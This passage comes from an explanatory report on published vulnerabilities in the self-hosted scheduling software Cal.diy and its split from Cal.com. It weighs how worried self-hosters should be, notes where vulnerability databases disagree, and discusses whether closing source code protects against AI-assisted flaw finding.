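|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-9303 | 23 May | Up to 4.9.4 | 4.3, medium | Actions in a logged-in user's name | None named |
| CVE-2026-9304 | 23 May | 4.9.0 to 4.9.4 | 5.0, medium | The server's ability to send requests to other machines | None named |
| CVE-2026-9349 | 24 May | 4.9.0 to 4.9.4 | 5.3, medium | Personal information connected with a booking | None named |
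| CVE-2026-63768 | 20 July | Up to and including 6.2.0 | 4.3, medium | Visitors, whom a trusted link could send to a fake site | Code change linked, no release |
| CVE-2026-16624 | 22 July | Before 6.2.0 | 9.6, critical | Teams' booking data and some video-call passwords | 6.2.0, according to OSV |
| CVE-2026-57858 | 12 August | 2.1.1 to 6.2.0 | 8.9, high | The browsers and login sessions of people who open a booking page | None named |

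The scores run from 0 to 10 and follow version 3 of CVSS, a common severity scale. Some databases show version 4 scores instead, which can differ. For example, INCIBE lists CVE-2026-9303 as 4.3 under version 3 and 2.1 under version 4.

"None named" means that the database entry does not list a fix. The maintainers may still have fixed the flaw in the current code, since doing so does not automatically update the entry.

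### How worried should a self-hoster be?

The three flaws from May were recorded only for old versions. OSV lists more than 200 releases between 4.9.4 and 6.2.0, the newest. The entries don't show whether any of these later releases still have the flaws. A self-hoster can hardly check for CVE-2026-9303, because its entry gives the faulty function as "unknown".

CVE-2026-9304 was a flaw in the protection meant to stop attackers from misusing the server to send requests. There is some reason to think the current code is safer, because Williams wrote that the company's engineers had strengthened this protection before handing over the repository. He did not mention the CVE, which was published a month later, so their changes may not address exactly the same flaw.

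CVE-2026-63768 and CVE-2026-57858 matter more because both affect 6.2.0 and there is no newer release to install. For CVE-2026-63768, OSV links to a code change in the Cal.diy repository and labels it a fix. Anyone who wants this change has to check that the maintainers accepted it, then build Cal.diy from the current code.

The description in OSV's entry for CVE-2026-63768 includes version 6.2.0, but the entry's list of affected versions stops at 6.1.16. An automatic scanner that relies on the list would miss the flaw in 6.2.0.

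The danger of CVE-2026-57858 depends on who has an account. To exploit it, an attacker must be able to edit an event type on the installation, and the flaw can then affect everyone who opens that event's booking page. A tutor who is the only user of a private server is at little risk unless someone steals the tutor's login. A company that sells hosted Cal.diy to strangers is at much greater risk, because any customer could attack visitors to their own page and perhaps spread the attack to other pages.

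CVE-2026-16624 has the highest score in the table but probably affects Cal.diy least. It let any logged-in user collect booking data from a team they did not belong to, and Cal.diy has no teams. An installation that moved from the old Cal.com with team records still in its database might be the exception.

The databases also differ on whether a fix exists. OSV lists 6.2.0 as the fixed version, released by early March, more than four months before the CVE appeared. According to OpenCVE, the vendor has provided no fix. OSV is more convincing because its version number comes from the official CVE record. OpenCVE's accompanying analysis is AI-generated and wrongly describes Cal.diy as a component of Cal.com.

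### Why counting CVEs is misleading

Cal.diy is the old Cal.com repository under a new name, so databases now file old Cal.com flaws under Cal.diy. For example, OSV's *CVE-2025-71389* (2026) describes a flaw, with a severity score of 10, that let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. The flaw came from Next.js, the web framework Cal.com is built on. The company fixed it in version 5.9.9, months before the split, but the entry appeared only on 23 July 2026. VulnCheck, the security firm that assigned the CVE number, lists the affected product as "cal.diy", a name that did not exist when 5.9.9 came out.

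Reports of three more old flaws appeared under the new name on the same day. Two of the flaws let attackers put harmful code into booking questions and affect versions up to 4.7.15. The third, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2024-58354* (2026), was in the repository's automated jobs rather than the scheduling program, and could have let an outsider take control of the repository.

INCIBE writes that no patched version is available for this last flaw, but the flaw is in the project's automated jobs, which users do not install, so a new release would not fix it. A takeover could still have harmed self-hosters if the attacker had added malicious code to the software they download. The project requires a maintainer to add a label before the full tests run on an outsider's change, which is a common way to reduce this kind of risk.

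The CVE counts in *calcom* could be misread as a sharp decline in security after the split. The paper lists four CVEs under Cal.com's name from March 2023 to January 2026, and eight under Cal.diy's from three months of 2026. Six of those eight cover only versions that were already old by then, and one is the flaw in the automated jobs. Only CVE-2026-63768 affects the latest release. The list also lacks CVE-2026-16624 and CVE-2026-57858.

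These entries list no versions released after the handover, so the flaws date from the years when Cal.com ran the project. The former interns who took over did not introduce them, but can fairly be judged on how quickly they fix the flaws others report.

### Notices that the vendor did not respond

All three May entries end with the statement that the vendor received an early warning and "did not respond in any way". They came through VulDB, a vulnerability database that also assigns CVE numbers. VulDB credits two of them to a user called Eric-z, whose report on CVE-2026-9349 is dated 24 April, ten days after the split. VulDB accepted the report 29 days later (Eric-z, 2026, *Submit #812177*).

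The notices do not identify the "vendor". VulDB may have written to Cal.com, which had just handed over the repository, or to the new maintainers. A message could easily have gone to the wrong people in those weeks. The flaws were also in old versions, so whoever read the message may have given it a low priority.

Someone should still have answered the three reports, because code demonstrating each flaw was public by the time the entries appeared. A short reply could have told self-hosters whether the current code was affected. In January, the company had published its own advisory with the affected versions, the fix and a statement about exploitation. Three unanswered reports in the first weeks suggest that self-hosters can no longer count on that kind of notice, though they do not prove that the maintainers ignore security.

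### Would a flaw in Cal.diy also work on Cal.com?

Pumfleet wrote that the production code had "significantly diverged", while Williams wrote that Cal.diy keeps the core scheduling logic and the booking flows. Both can be true if Cal.com rewrote some parts of the program and kept others. How much closing the code protects customers depends on which parts changed.

A flaw found in Cal.diy works against the private product only if the hosted service still contains the faulty code, an attacker can reach it, and the company has not already fixed it or blocked the attack in another way, such as with a firewall. The login flaw of January 2026 met the first two conditions because the hosted service and the public code handled tokens in the same way at the time. If the company has since completely rewritten that code, a similar flaw in Cal.diy's login code will probably not work against Cal.com's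 customers.

CVE-2026-57858 is more worrying for the company. The flaw has been in the code for public booking pages since version 2.1.1, and Cal.diy kept the booking flow. If the private product still has the same code, an attacker could exploit the flaw by opening a free account on the hosted service, without access to anyone's server. The company may have fixed or replaced that code, but there is no public evidence of this.

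CVE-2026-16624 is listed under Cal.diy but is more relevant to Cal.com's commercial product, because teams now exist only in the private code. The flaw would have put Cal.com's customers at risk if the company had not already fixed it. The version OSV lists as fixed predates the split, so the private code very likely includes the fix.

Outsiders cannot measure the overlap because they can read only one of the two programs. Testing the hosted service does not settle the question, since programs with different code can behave alike. Williams's engineers compared the public and private code line by line to prepare the split, so the company could have published a rough figure, but he gave none. Businesses that pay to run the private code themselves could make the comparison, but they would have to keep the result private if their contracts require secrecy.

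The overlap also creates two problems that did not exist when there was one codebase. When Cal.diy's maintainers fix a flaw in public, attackers can work out from the fix what was wrong, and can use that knowledge against Cal.com's hosted service if it has the same flaw and the company's engineers do not copy the fix promptly. The company can also fix a flaw privately, and Cal.diy's maintainers may never learn of it unless the engineers keep copying fixes across as they did before the handover. The first problem should shrink as the two programs diverge, but the second will last as long as they share any old code.

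### Is closing the code only security through obscurity?

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not to know how a system works. Specialists have long distrusted it, because secrets leak and hiding a flaw does not fix it. FOSS Force applied the phrase to Cal.com and argued that AI had made hiding source code even less useful. Its example was an AI model that could read machine code from 1986. Machine code is what a processor runs, and it is very hard for people to understand. If AI can analyse it, a company that sells a program without its source code no longer hides much.

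The example fits software that customers install, but not a hosted service. Cal.com's main program runs on the company's own servers, so an attacker has no machine code to give to an AI model. They see only the code that runs in the browser and the server's responses to their requests. They can still find flaws such as a missing permission check by sending requests and examining the responses, but this takes longer than reading source code and gives the company a chance to notice.

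Closing the repository makes new and rewritten code harder to attack, although the copies held by paying self-hosters could leak. It does very little to protect the old code, which is still public.

Closing the code also makes it harder for outside researchers to help Cal.com find flaws. Researchers like jaydns can no longer read the production code, so they have to test the live service, which may get them into legal trouble unless the company permits it. It is unclear how many reports Cal.com will miss as a result, because neither HEAL Security nor Underhill says whether the January researchers worked from the source code.

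Keeping code private is a poor substitute for fixing its flaws, but it can be a reasonable additional measure. The objection to closing the code would be much stronger if Cal.com had then stopped looking for flaws, but it was still running AI scanners in May.

### Pumfleet's argument at Web Summit

According to the transcript on apenwarr.ca, Pumfleet said at Web Summit in Vancouver that AI had become good enough to build production software only in the last 18 to 24 months, and had become better at breaking software at the same time. He repeated his April point that AI tools disagree, adding that two models can review the same code change differently, so the company had no "single source of truth" about whether its application was secure.

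This is a good reason for caution, but closing the code is not the only possible response. If no scanner can show that a program is safe, the company is just as unsure after hiding the code. Closure stops attackers from running the same scanners on it, but it also stops outside researchers, whose additional scans might have been especially useful because the tools all find different things.

Pumfleet also suggested that governments could use export controls or laws to "equalize" access to AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos, as long as they did not overreach. He compared AI models to the stock market, where regulation lets everyone trade on fair terms.

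On the same panel, Avery Pennarun, the head of Tailscale, was more optimistic. He agreed that attackers would have caused serious trouble if they had got Mythos first, but he called the restricted release "a gift" because it gave defenders time to repair their software. He pointed out that most code has never had a security review, and that AI can now examine every change. He therefore expected software to become harder to attack, not to produce an endless supply of new flaws.

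Pennarun's argument fits Tailscale better than it fits a volunteer project. He said that companies whose software everybody depends on would have to pay a lot for the best AI defence, while the price of models about a year old would collapse. Cal.com can probably afford several commercial scanners, but Williams did not mention any plan to share the company's scan results with Cal.diy's maintainers. The maintainers may have to use cheaper models, while attackers with more money can run better tools on the same public code.

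Pennarun advised keeping small programs off the public internet when the best protection is too expensive for them. That could work for a private team calendar, but a tutor's booking page has to be open to pupils who have never visited it.
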